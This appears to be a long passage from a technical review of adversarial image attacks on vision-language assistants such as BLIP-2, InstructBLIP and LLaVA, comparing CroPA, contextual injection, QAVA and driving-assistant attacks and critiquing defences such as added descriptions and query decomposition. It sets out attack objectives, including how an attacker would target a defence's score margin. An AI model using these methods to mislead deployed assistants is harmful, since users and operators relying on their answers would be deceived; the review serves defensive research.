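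They tested 21 target words with CroPA's prompts and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

| | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 37.0 | 28.3 | 4.9 |
| Summed loss | 47.1 | 38.6 | 26.3 |
| CroPA | 67.5 | 40.5 | 33.9 |
| Contextual injection | 83.5 | 62.4 | 59.1 |

On LLaVA, images optimised for one prompt almost never worked with another, while contextual injection succeeded more than half the time. Both context terms seem necessary. On BLIP-2, the success rate was 48.7% with only the visual term and 44.7% with only the text term, the latter about the same as for the summed loss.

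The attack worked best when the target was something that can appear in a photograph. On BLIP-2 it succeeded for 92.5% of prompts when the target was a common object, and for 73.4% when it was a word like "sorry" or "good". For "bad" the success rate was 37.0%, well below CroPA's 62.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to such words having no clear visual counterpart.

### What the reproduction confirmed

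*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments on OpenFlamingo with the original code. The overall success rate for "unknown" was 77%, compared with the 74% that Luo and colleagues reported. For "metaphor", both groups got 87%. CroPA again beat the summed loss, and adding prompts again did not close the gap.

Mittal and colleagues reported reproducing all four claims they checked, but some of their results are less favourable to CroPA. Overall success rose as the attack ran longer, but the rates for individual tasks went up and down. CroPA was still weak on captions. With "not sure" as the target, it succeeded on 0.1% of them, compared with 17% in the original paper. The attack also took more than six hours for 50 images on a large graphics card, or about seven minutes per image.

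The reproduction doesn't show how much the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Mittal and colleagues write that the two sets were distinct, but the table they refer to lists target texts such as "too late", not questions.

They also strengthened the attack by giving it a better starting point. An image generator draws the target text, and the attacker first alters the photograph so that its encoding resembles that of the drawing. They report that average success over five targets on BLIP-2 rose from 80% to 92%, and on captions from 61% to 95%. The size of the gain is doubtful because their BLIP-2 figures for CroPA on "unknown" and "I am sorry" match their Flamingo figures to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error. For "unknown" on BLIP-2, Luo and colleagues had measured 86% for plain CroPA, which the improved version beats by only four points.

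Yang and colleagues reported 93.6% for contextual injection on BLIP-2 with "bomb" as the target, but Mittal and colleagues measured 42.0%. Yang and colleagues had themselves measured only 55.5% for CroPA on BLIP-2 with "unknown" as the target, while CroPA's inventors reported 86%.

Scoring may explain part of this, but it is more likely that each group spent less effort tuning the attack it compared with its own. Luo and colleagues required an exact match, whereas Yang and colleagues present the answer "A dog in this image" as a success for "dog". That more generous rule should have raised CroPA's score in Yang and colleagues' tests, but the score was lower. It would be better to test a defence against both attacks and tune each one separately.

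### QAVA: wrong answers to unknown questions

A user who asks about a hat and gets the answer "unknown" can at least tell that something has gone wrong, but an untargeted attack can produce a plausible wrong answer. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents an untargeted attack designed for an attacker who does not know what the user will ask.

QAVA, short for query-agnostic visual attack, targets the Q-former in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. In InstructBLIP the Q-former reads the question and condenses the picture into 32 vectors, which are all that the language model receives of it. The attacker draws some questions at random from VQA V2, usually ten, with no regard to what the picture shows. For each question tᵢ, the attack pushes the Q-former's output away from what it was for the clean image:

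maximise ‖Q(e(x + δ), t₁) − Q(e(x), t₁)‖² + … + ‖Q(e(x + δ), tₖ) − Q(e(x), tₖ)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here e is the image encoder and Q the Q-former. The attack never runs the language model, which saves about 80% of the memory.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 32 photographs from VQA V2 with 50 questions each. They scored the replies against people's answers, so a harmless change of wording affects the score less than in the untargeted tests of CroPA. The table shows the scores of InstructBLIP with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna under 20 rounds of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

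| Attack | All questions | Yes or no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.00 | 94.29 | 69.68 | 66.98 |
| End-to-end, on the 50 test questions | 42.41 | 71.13 | 50.59 | 17.56 |
| End-to-end, on 25 random questions | 54.53 | 80.79 | 54.26 | 33.65 |
| QAVA, on 10 random questions | 44.85 | 73.83 | 43.25 | 22.11 |

An end-to-end attack that used only one of the test questions left the overall score at 57.07. QAVA lowered the score much further without using any of the test questions, and came within three points of the attack that used all 50.

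Accuracy on yes-or-no questions again fell least, but guessing explains much of the accuracy that remained. InstructBLIP lost three quarters of its margin over the question-only model for VQA V2 on yes-or-no questions, and nearly all of it overall. This comparison is as rough as the earlier ones with the question-only model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the version of InstructBLIP that Cui and colleagues had used, with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. QAVA removed 37% of its score, whereas the encoder-only attack had removed 26% at the same budget. The questions differed and the sample of 32 photographs was small, but the larger drop is consistent with some of the earlier resilience having come from an attack that didn't take questions into account.

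It is less clear whether QAVA matches a good attack on a known question, as Zhang and colleagues suggest it does. They compared QAVA with an end-to-end attack that knew the question, using VizWiz, which pairs each photograph with one question from a blind person. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 63.71% under the end-to-end attack and 59.04% under QAVA. It stayed far above zero in both cases, and the attack with less information did more damage. Both results suggest that the end-to-end attack was too weak to show how much an attacker loses by not knowing the question.

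Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain why irrelevant questions work so well. One clue is that the number of questions hardly mattered. A single random question lowered the score to 45.70, and 25 lowered it to 44.07. Questions that another assistant wrote for each photograph lowered it to 43.26. QAVA probably damages the 32 vectors so broadly that they retain little information for answering any question. InstructBLIP's captions also got worse. Their score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles ones that people wrote, fell from 160.5 to 16.9.

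### The attacker still needs a similar model

An attacker using a cross-prompt attack doesn't need to know the question, but still needs to know the model. Luo and colleagues found that CroPA images optimised for BLIP-2 produced the target answer for 8% of prompts on InstructBLIP, and those optimised for InstructBLIP did so for 6% on BLIP-2. QAVA's untargeted images transferred well between the same two model families. They had much less effect on LLaVA, which has no Q-former. Its score fell from 78.32 to 63.86 in the attack's best case.

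This limit may protect users from an altered picture on a public web page more than the wording of their questions does. It does not protect a product built on an open model, because the attacker can download the same weights.

### Reworded instructions for driving assistants

Some systems face a narrower range of prompts. A driving assistant, for example, gets differently worded instructions that mean much the same thing, such as requests to say what the car should do next. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes ADvLM, an attack that exploits this.

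The attacker starts with one instruction and generates many variants of it. For each variant, the attack computes the semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies, and it favours variants that are worded differently but have low entropy. The attacker then optimises the images against the resulting library of prompts, which all share one intention. A separate part of the method keeps the attack effective as the car moves and the camera's view changes.

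This is a realistic case of the prompt-range attacker. An operator would gain little by randomly rewording a fixed instruction if the attacker's library already covers such rewordings. CroPA's images had to work across questions about hats, clouds and museum labels, so optimising an image against prompts that all mean the same thing should be easier, although testing this would require a comparison on the same models and images.

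*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses no instructions in this part of its attack. It compares the camera images with two fixed descriptions, "A safe driving scenario" and "An unsafe driving scenario", and alters the images until they match the wrong description better. This is meant to corrupt the overall judgement of safety, on which many driving decisions depend. The attacker's knowledge of the prompt is similar to that of the attacker in Cui and colleagues' experiments, but its target is much better suited to what the assistant will have to decide.

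### Long prompts, true descriptions and split questions

The experiments with CroPA, contextual injection and QAVA used short prompts. They didn't test long prompts, prompts that contain true information about the picture, or systems that split a question and combine the answers. A defender would want to use these measures, and the attacks' high success rates may not hold against them.

The closest thing to a test of longer prompts used Flamingo, which accepts extra images as worked examples before the task. Luo and colleagues optimised their images without such examples, then added two at test time. CroPA's overall success fell from 74% to 70%. In the reproduction, it fell from 77% to 66% overall and from 42% to 3% on captions, but stayed at 99% on questions about the particular image. Extra context can therefore break an attack optimised without it, at least for some tasks, but an attacker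 who expected the examples could include them in the optimisation.

The evidence on true descriptions is only indirect. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues put a false sentence such as "This image shows a dog" before the prompt. BLIP-2 then gave the false answer 74% of the time for "dog", 46% for "bomb" and 11% for "unknown". A plain statement in the prompt can evidently outweigh the image, so a true statement might also outweigh an altered image. The attacker could respond by adding similar statements to the prompts used in the attack.

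The published success rates could overstate or understate how well these attacks work against decomposed questions. CroPA, with a hundred prompts, made BLIP-2 answer "unknown" to 95% of general questions, many of which ask whether an object is present. A system that combined such answers would get almost no useful information from them, but it could easily detect that "unknown" is not a proper reply to a yes-or-no question.

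To deceive that system without being noticed, the attacker would need consistent answers, such as "no" when it asks about a sheep and "yes" when it asks about a dog. The summed loss allows this if each prompt has its own target. Luo, Yang and their colleagues gave every prompt the same target, so their results don't show how many different false answers a single image can cause.

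## Adding a description to the prompt

Yang and colleagues found that a false sentence such as "This image shows a dog" often made BLIP-2 give a false answer. A true sentence might therefore help a model answer correctly despite an altered image. Cui and colleagues tested this on naming the main object in COCO photographs. They had LLaVA write a general one-sentence description of each class of object, then added the description of the correct class to the prompt, leaving the altered images and the question unchanged.

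Every picture of a sheep gets the same descriptive sentence, with nothing specific to the photograph. The published example begins "Sheep have a head with two large, curved horns". The researchers could choose the matching sentence only because they already knew the correct answer.

### Better than with the clean picture

The table gives the percentage of photographs whose main object each assistant named correctly.

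| | Clean | PGD, normal | PGD, strong | APGD, normal | APGD, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 87.51 | 48.25 | 22.58 | 52.06 | 8.11 |
| LLaVA, description | 93.74 | 73.62 | 57.06 | 72.61 | 37.65 |
| BLIP-2 | 86.47 | 28.64 | 2.98 | 31.39 | 2.37 |
| BLIP-2, description | 97.67 | 87.54 | 94.92 | 87.29 | 98.43 |
| InstructBLIP | 89.89 | 21.09 | 3.66 | 22.35 | 2.18 |
| InstructBLIP, description | 88.94 | 66.92 | 71.61 | 68.74 | 89.22 |

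Under normal APGD, the description raised LLaVA's accuracy from 52.06% to 72.61%. Under strong APGD, it raised BLIP-2's from 2.37% to 98.43%, higher than the 97.67% BLIP-2 reached with the same description and an unaltered picture.

BLIP-2 most likely took the answer from the description and ignored the picture, as Cui and colleagues also suspect. If the description had helped it make better use of a damaged picture, the intact picture should still have worked at least as well. The attack had also reduced the image encoder's accuracy to 0.01%. The scoring counts a word copied from the prompt as a correct reading of the image, because it turns the assistant's answer into a phrase such as "a photo of a sheep" and looks for the most similar class.

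BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also did better under the strong attacks than under the normal ones. But an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.2 could also use the images from the normal attack, which change each pixel by at most 8/255. With the description, BLIP-2's accuracy against such an attacker is therefore at most 87.29%, its accuracy under the normal attack.

### The same share of mistakes, attacked or not

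The description also helped LLaVA and BLIP-2 with clean photographs, where there was no attack to resist. To compare the two effects, let the share of mistakes removed be

1 − (error rate with the description / error rate without it)

For BLIP-2 on clean images, the error rate fell from 13.53% to 2.33%, so the description removed 83% of the errors. The next table shows this percentage for all the conditions above.

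| | Clean | PGD, normal | PGD, strong | APGD, normal | APGD, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 50 | 49 | 45 | 43 | 32 |
| BLIP-2 | 83 | 83 | 95 | 81 | 98 |
| InstructBLIP | −9 | 58 | 71 | 60 | 89 |

At the normal budget, the description removed about the same share of BLIP-2's mistakes as it did on clean images. Under CW, a much weaker attack on these models, the shares were 83% and 82%. LLaVA's mistakes fell by about half both on clean images and under normal PGD. This is what one would expect if the description supplied the answer in a fixed share of the cases where the picture had failed to, whatever the reason. Some of the clean mistakes probably came from photographs with several objects, where the description also gave away information about the label because it indicated which object the researchers regarded as the main one.

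InstructBLIP doesn't fit this account. The description slightly increased its mistakes on clean images but cut its mistakes under attack by more than half. InstructBLIP may have relied on the picture when it was clear and on the text when it wasn't, which would be sensible if the text were reliable.

### Why LLaVA gained less

LLaVA reached only 37.65% with the description under strong APGD, which had reduced its encoder's accuracy to 0.15%. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the Q-former in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which blends text and picture, but they didn't test this.

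InstructBLIP and LLaVA use the same language model, so that alone can't explain the gap between them. They also differ in their encoders, their training and the wording of the question. LLaVA had to answer in a single word or phrase, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP got a prompt in the form "Question: … Short answer:", which looks like a reading exercise when a descriptive sentence is added. BLIP-2 showed the largest effect but fits the proposed explanation worst, because in its standard design the Q-former processes only the picture and the text goes straight to the language model. InstructBLIP added the text to the Q-former's input.

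The strong attack may also have left BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP with no recognisable object to compete with the one in the prompt. In the paper's supplement, Cui and colleagues show the models' answers for a photograph of a white cockatoo after strong APGD. BLIP-2 described an orange background with many circles and InstructBLIP an orange spiral pattern, while LLaVA described a forest with strange creatures. However, both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP mistook an altered image of a doughnut for a vase on a table, so a few examples can't settle the question.

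### What the description does to a picture without a sheep

Every photograph in the experiment contained the object that the prompt described. A constructed example with made-up numbers shows what this leaves out. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive when the answer is more likely than not and negative when it is less likely. Assume that the assistant adds up what the picture and the text contribute:

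log-odds of "sheep" = contribution of the picture + contribution of the text

Suppose a clean photograph of a sheep contributes +4, an altered one −3, and a photograph without sheep −4. The description of a sheep contributes +5, and an ordinary prompt nothing.

| Picture | Log-odds without description | Probability | Log-odds with description | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, clean | +4 | 0.98 | +9 | over 0.99 |
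| Sheep, altered | −3 | 0.05 | +2 | 0.88 |
| No sheep, clean | −4 | 0.02 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Sheep, altered more strongly | −6 | 0.002 | −1 | 0.27 |

Adding the description corrects the assistant's answer about the altered photograph. But it also makes the assistant report a sheep in an unaltered picture of an empty field, and it still fails against an attack that reaches −6.

Adding the same amount to every picture's score doesn't help the assistant tell pictures apart. It only lowers the threshold for answering "sheep" from 0 to −5, which the operator could also do directly. A contribution of +5 corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1, so it would be justified if nearly every picture that came with this description showed a sheep. In the experiment all of them did, so an assistant that trusted the text completely would have scored 100%.

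If the assistant ignores the picture, only the +5 remains, which gives a probability of 0.99. BLIP-2's score under strong APGD is closer to this case than to the last row of the table. Real assistants don't necessarily add the two contributions, and they may give the picture less weight when it makes no sense.

Cui and colleagues hope for something better than a lower bar. They think the description may help the language model to recover attributes of the object from the damaged picture and match them with the right name. If so, a sentence about horns and wool should raise the log-odds of "sheep" further when there are traces of horns and wool to find. With s for the change in log-odds that the description causes, the effect would be

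recovery = (average s over altered pictures with a sheep) − (average s over altered pictures without one)

In the constructed example, this value is zero because s is always 5. A positive value would be evidence that the assistant uses the description to read the picture. Cui and colleagues couldn't compute it because they had no pictures without the described object.

The missing pictures matter most for the proposed use, which is searching manipulated images for a particular target, such as an illicit object. Such a system would send the same description with every picture, and most pictures wouldn't contain the target, so its value depends on how many false alarms the description causes. Jiang and colleagues list added context among the promising defences in their survey but don't raise this problem.

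Outside an experiment, someone also has to supply the description. If the assistant writes it from the altered picture, the description will repeat the error the attack caused. If the person who uploads the picture writes it, an attacker can lie in the text as well. A trusted record, such as a shop's own catalogue, avoids both problems, but an assistant that repeats the record doesn't help an operator who wants to check the picture against it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the correct description is usually unknown, so they ask about each candidate object in turn, using a separate description for each.

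### Random text helps too, against a different attack

A description makes the prompt longer, narrows the topic and gives true information about the answer. Any of these might have raised the scores. In the sheep example, a more specific question was not enough, because LLaVA answered "None" when asked what animal was in the altered photograph. But that is only one picture, and the description that led to a correct answer changed the prompt's length, topic and information together.

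Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tried adding text to the prompt that contains no information about the picture. They tested LLaVA with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their attacks had full access to the model and a budget of 8/255. They ran PGD and APGD for 100 steps, and FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, for one. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs, where higher is better.

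| Text before the caption request | 7B, clean | 7B, FGSM | 7B, PGD | 7B, APGD | 13B, clean | 13B, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.0 | 95.6 | 22.8 | 12.5 | 123.7 | 7.0 |
| Random letters and digits | 120.9 | 108.2 | 105.4 | 94.6 | 120.5 | 111.7 |
| Sentence about clouds over an ancient city | 108.0 | 101.1 | 97.1 | 88.5 | 120.7 | 111.1 |
| Warning that the image could be perturbed | 112.8 | 105.4 | 101.6 | 91.5 | 125.3 | 113.5 |
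| Statement that the image is perturbed | 64.1 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 122.1 | 114.7 |

For the 7B model, random characters helped more under APGD than any warning did. The characters contain no information about sheep or attacks, so neither specificity nor true information can explain the gain.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the models pay more attention to their inputs when they struggle to relate the image to the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the attack had optimised the images for the original prompt. With that prompt, the score was 12.5 after 100 rounds of APGD and 95.6 after the single step of FGSM. With random characters in front of the prompt, the scores were 94.6 and 108.2. Changing the prompt therefore removed most of the extra damage from the longer attack. CroPA's inventors similarly found that images optimised for one prompt often failed on others.

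The results on VQA V2, where a second language model rewrote the questions, help to separate the effect of length from that of other changes in wording. Rephrasing the questions was a better defence than lengthening them. Under APGD, the 7B model's accuracy was 26.73% with the original questions, 48.84% with rephrased ones and 42.24% with longer ones. Lengthening also did more harm on clean images, where it lowered accuracy from 70.00% to 57.14%, while rephrasing lowered it by less than two points.

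Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report gains from warning the assistant about a possible attack in the question, with accuracies of about 50% for the 7B model. But in the instructions in the paper's appendix, they tell the rewriting model about the attack and ask it for a longer question with the same meaning, without asking it to pass on the warning. The rewritten questions may have contained no warning, in which case these results are further examples of gains from rephrasing.

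The paper presents its results as evidence that, contrary to Cui and colleagues, a defender doesn't need to add information from the image. But the two experiments used attacks with different weaknesses. Cui and colleagues altered their images without using a prompt, so the images weren't fitted to a particular wording that a new sentence could disrupt. Adding random characters to the prompt would probably have helped little with those images, and the gain more likely came from the answer in the description. Cui and colleagues could have tested this by putting random characters where they put the description.

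The wording of a prompt can affect robustness even when it doesn't reveal the answer. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes a way to tune the text prompts of models like CLIP for robustness. Each candidate class has its own phrase, so changing the wording doesn't reveal which class is correct. This makes the effect of wording easier to isolate in CLIP, but the results may not carry over to an assistant that reads the prompt and writes an answer.

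### Controls for a fair test

A test of added descriptions needs several other versions of the prompt and the picture. The table lists them with what each would reveal.

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Random text as long as the description | The effect of a longer or merely different prompt |
| A true hint that fits many classes, such as "The main object is an animal" | The effect of narrowing the topic |
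| The description without the name of the object | How often the assistant copies the name |
| The correct description with a blank image | The accuracy available from the text alone |
| The description of another class | How often a wrong text overrides the picture |
| The description with altered pictures that lack the object | The rate of false alarms |

Cui and colleagues report none of these controls. The blank image control is also used to correct question-answering scores for guessing, and it matters more here because the description nearly gives the answer. Removing the object's name is less conclusive, because a language model can identify the animal from a mention of horns and wool without seeing the picture.

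A stricter way to score the test would be to ask about each photograph twice, once with the correct description and once with a wrong one, and count the photograph as correct only if the assistant names the right object both times. An assistant that repeats the text would score zero, and one that ignores the text would score no better than it does without a description. Only an assistant that uses the correct description and rejects the wrong one could score higher than that.

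### An attacker who expects the description

Cui and colleagues reused the images from their encoder-only attack and did not compute any attack that took the description into account. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Bhagwatkar and colleagues also don't report recomputing the images for the changed prompts.

An exact-prompt attacker would run the end-to-end attack with the description already in front of the question. This attacker knows what the photograph shows, so they can roughly guess what a description of it will contain. If the wording is uncertain, they can have any language model write a hundred descriptions of sheep and average over them. In the constructed example, the attack succeeds once the picture contributes less than −5. Only an experiment could show whether small pixel changes can lower the picture's contribution that far in a real assistant.

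A targeted attack might work better here than a stronger version of the old attack. Cui and colleagues confirm in their supplement that all their attacks were untargeted. On BLIP-2, this approach seems to have backfired at the strong budget, since the model relied on the text instead. A targeted attack could give the language model clear evidence of a dog that conflicts with the description of a sheep.

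## One yes-or-no question for each candidate object

Because the correct description is usually unknown, Cui and colleagues tried a description for every object on a fixed list and chose the object with the highest confidence. They call this query decomposition.

### The procedure and its cost

For a list of K candidate classes, it works as follows:

1. Before any picture arrives, have a language model write a one-sentence description of each class.
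2. For each class c, send the assistant the picture, the description of c and the question whether c is in the picture.
3. Read the assistant's confidence s(c) from the last layer of the language model, which gives a score to every possible next word.
4. Answer with the class that has the highest s(c).

Cui and colleagues don't give the wording of the question or say which score they compared. The natural choice for s(c) is the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

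The procedure takes K model calls per picture, whereas a plain question takes one. The experiment needed 20 calls per picture, but the full class list of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, would need 1,000. Cui and colleagues concede that this may look like brute force and point out that the calls can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. LLaVA's visual tokens don't depend on the question, so the image encoder needs to run only once per picture. Each call also needs to produce only one word.

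Computing time is still a practical obstacle. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) computed a separate score for each ImageNet class. This took 1,000 times as long per picture as a direct answer, so they ran that test on a sample of 1,000 pictures.

### Higher accuracy with 20 candidates

Cui and colleagues tested the procedure only on LLaVA, with the same encoder-only attacks as before. For each picture, they drew 20 classes at random and made sure the correct one was among them. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with that of the plain question.

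| | Clean | PGD, normal | PGD, strong | APGD, normal | APGD, strong | CW, normal | CW, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, plain | 87.51 | 48.25 | 22.58 | 52.06 | 8.11 | 80.64 | 77.10 |
| COCO, decomposed | 98.42 | 65.30 | 35.88 | 66.98 | 23.88 | 95.27 | 93.68 |
| ImageNet, plain | 28.10 | 10.34 | 3.44 | 11.46 | 4.72 | 21.00 | 19.44 |
| ImageNet, decomposed | 90.62 | 58.52 | 29.96 | 57.26 | 27.16 | 87.72 | 86.94 |

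Decomposition did better in every column. The differences on ImageNet are too large to be due to chance. LLaVA's scores there are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests a sample of 5,000 pictures and a standard error below one point.

### The plain question had no short list

The plain COCO scores are identical to LLaVA's scores without a description in the earlier experiment on naming the main object, so Cui and colleagues evidently reused them. They don't mention a list of 20 classes for that experiment. The plain system therefore apparently had to pick the right class from all the classes, rather than from the 20 given to the decomposed system.

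The ImageNet scores also support this. Cui and colleagues report 71.47% for the image encoder on clean pictures. Zhang and colleagues measured 74.8% for a CLIP encoder with all 1,000 classes and 97.5% with 20, so the 71.47% is consistent with using the full list. They also tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 without a list, and it scored 24.3%, close to the plain score of 28.10%.

A short list alone can produce most of the gain on clean pictures. When Zhang and colleagues put 20 class names into a single prompt, again drawn at random with the correct one included, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.0% on ImageNet, up from 22.8% without a list. That 59-point rise took one call per picture and no descriptions, while Cui and colleagues gained 63 points from the whole procedure.

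The short list also protects against the attack in a way that has nothing to do with the prompt. Suppose an attack raises r wrong classes above the correct one, out of N classes in total. On the full list the system is then always wrong. With 19 wrong classes drawn at random, it is still right if none of the r is among them, which has the probability

(N − 1 − r choose 19) / (N − 1 choose 19)

The next table gives this probability in percent, using COCO's standard list of 80 classes.

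| Wrong classes above the correct one | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | COCO, 80 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 76 |
| 5 | 91 | 24 |
| 10 | 82 | 5 |
| 35 | 50 | under 1 |

If an attack put ten wrong classes ahead of the right one on every ImageNet picture, accuracy would be 0% on the full list and 82% on the short one, even though the attack would affect the assistant equally in both cases.

The CW results fit this explanation. CW succeeds as soon as one wrong class overtakes the correct one, and on ImageNet a list of 20 classes leaves out that wrong class 98% of the time. Normal CW cut the encoder's accuracy on the full list from 71.47% to 11.62%, but the decomposed system lost only three points. Some of that robustness is due to LLaVA, which resisted CW fairly well on COCO even with the plain question.

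In practice, nobody could draw such a list, because guaranteeing that it contains the correct class requires knowing the answer. Without that guarantee, 20 random ImageNet classes would include the correct one only 2% of the time. A real system would have to ask about every class that might appear, which would require the full amount of computation and include every competing class.

### Relative and absolute losses

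Cui and colleagues judge robustness by the relative drop in accuracy. On ImageNet, normal PGD removed 35% of the decomposed system's accuracy and 63% of the plain system's. But the decomposed system lost more percentage points, 32.1 compared with 17.8 for the plain system, which started at only 28.1% accuracy.

The relative drop is roughly the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong. It is a fair way to compare two systems when they get similar pictures right under similar conditions. Here the decomposed system got most of its extra correct answers on an easier task, so its smaller relative drop may not mean that its prompts resist the attack. On COCO, the decomposed system dropped less in both absolute and relative terms, losing 33.1 points (34%) compared with 39.3 points (45%) for the plain system.

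The table shows the percentage of mistakes removed, the measure used above for the added description. This measure also helps to separate robustness from general accuracy.

| | Clean | PGD, normal | PGD, strong | APGD, normal | APGD, strong | CW, normal | CW, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 87 | 33 | 17 | 31 | 17 | 76 | 72 |
| ImageNet | 87 | 54 | 27 | 52 | 24 | 84 | 84 |

Decomposition removed most mistakes on clean pictures but far fewer under PGD and APGD. A measure that specifically counteracted the attack should show the opposite pattern. Cui and colleagues' method looks more like a better classifier for an easier task, and the attack still damages its performance badly.

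The procedure also did worse under PGD and APGD than the prompt with only the correct description. Under strong PGD on COCO, LLaVA reached 57.06% with that description and 35.88% with decomposition, even though decomposition had the shorter list. This is probably because the single description revealed the answer, whereas 20 descriptions favour no particular class.

### Several changes at once

Cui and colleagues shortened the list, added descriptions, replaced an open question with yes-or-no questions about whether each object was present, and compared scores instead of reading a written answer. Their results can't establish which of these changes helped.

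Comparing scores can raise accuracy on its own. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA score every ImageNet class name as an answer to one open question, then took the most probable name. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 22.8% to about 35%, and to 47.6% when they also adjusted each score for how probable the name was without the picture. This adjustment might help decomposition too, since an assistant may be more likely to answer "yes" to some descriptions than to others regardless of the picture.

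Existence questions aren't robust in themselves, as LLaVA's losses on POPE showed.

A fair test would use the same candidates throughout and add one change at a time:

| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The plain answer, matched to the 20 candidates | The shorter list |
| One question that names all 20 candidates | Telling the assistant what the options are |
| One existence question per candidate | Splitting the question and comparing scores |
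| The same questions with descriptions | The descriptions |
| The same questions with each description moved to another class | A check on whether the content matters |

The first condition requires no new model calls, because Cui and colleagues already had LLaVA's plain answers and could have matched them to the shorter lists.

### An attacker who knows the candidates

Comparing scores has one advantage over asking a single yes-or-no question. The table shows made-up log-odds of "yes" for three candidates when the picture shows a sheep.

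| Picture | Sheep | Dog | Bench | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +4 | −3 | −4 | Sheep |
| Altered without knowledge of the procedure | −1 | −2 | −4 | Sheep |
| Altered to put the dog above the sheep | −1 | +1 | −4 | Dog |

In the second row the assistant would deny that the picture shows a sheep, but the system still gives the right answer because the other candidates score even lower. Text that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change which candidate scores highest, so a description that only makes "yes" more likely across the board is not a problem as long as one of the candidates is in the picture. If none is, the system still names one. The operator could set a minimum score to prevent this, but would then have to worry about false alarms again.

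A full-pipeline attacker would go after the comparison itself. With y for the correct class, the attacker solves

minimise s(y) − max s(c) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the maximum is over all the wrong candidates c and the scores are those for the altered picture. The system errs as soon as this margin falls below zero. The attacker can lower the score of the correct class, raise that of its strongest rival, or do some of each, and can ignore the other candidates unless one of them takes the lead.

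This attacker can reproduce every prompt used in query decomposition, because the candidate list is fixed and the system writes the descriptions in advance. The attacker can also compute gradients through the scores, which come directly from the language model without any random choice or generated text in between. If an operator varied the candidates, the attacker could average over possible lists, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).

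LLaVA answers all 20 questions from the same visual tokens, so the answers are not independent, and only one question asks about the sheep. *PDA* (2026) describes a different decomposition, in which several overlapping questions check an object's attributes.

The defender mainly hopes that the description makes the correct object's score hard to lower or a rival's score hard to raise. Only an attack on the actual margin between these scores could test this. Cui and colleagues didn't run one, and nobody else appears to have published one.

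### Attacks on parts of the procedure

Attackers can change the individual scores. In *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) generated pictures that make an assistant answer "yes" when asked whether it sees an object that isn't there. They optimised the picture's encoding to make "yes" more likely, using a new wording of the question at each step, and had an image generator turn the result into a natural-looking picture. In one example, a banana's stem resembled the edge of a knife, and several assistants reported a knife.

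The method worked on 28.1% of the starting pictures for LLaVA-1.6 and 29.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. When people checked the pictures, they agreed in 89% of responses that the object was absent. An earlier method, *DASH* (2025), also optimises pictures to get a high probability of "yes" when the object is absent. However, Yazdan Parast and colleagues made visible changes, with no limit on how much each pixel could change, and their questions contained no descriptions. They raised the score of a rival object but didn't have to overcome a real object that was also being asked about.

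*VIP* (2025) covers the other half of the task, with an attack that hides a chosen object from the assistant while keeping the caption close to the original. An attacker might need both effects in one picture to defeat query decomposition.

An attack can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered pictures within a budget of 8/255 and rejected any change that affected even one character of the answer. They measured how often a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA, the median over seven confidence measures on POPE fell from 0.745 to 0.000 when the attacker knew which answers were correct. An attacker without this knowledge still reduced the figure to 0.304 on the two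 measures that allowed the test.

This matters for query decomposition when the assistant says "yes" to several candidates, as it may for a photograph with several objects. The attacker could then change the winner without changing any yes-or-no answer. If the assistant says "yes" only to the sheep, an attack that preserves the answers can't change the winner. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also altered a separate picture for each question and direction, whereas an attacker targeting query decomposition would have to shift two scores in opposite directions with one picture.

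### Existence questions put to several models

A later defence, *ORCA* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025), also relies on existence questions but puts them to more than one model. A language model with no access to the image sends the questions to the assistant, an object detector and two smaller vision models. If their answers about an object conflict, the language model has the assistant describe the object and turns the description into new questions. For instance, if the assistant mentions a person in a brown shirt, the language model queries the other models about what is wearing a brown shirt. This continues for at most three rounds.

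Yu and colleagues report that ORCA raised three assistants' POPE scores on attacked pictures by an average of 20.11 points. On clean pictures, the average gain was 22.2 points. One of the assistants, mPLUG-Owl, went from 54.00% to 94.67% accuracy on a clean subset, so ORCA was largely making up for a weak assistant by consulting better models. The gain under attack is no larger than one would expect from that alone.

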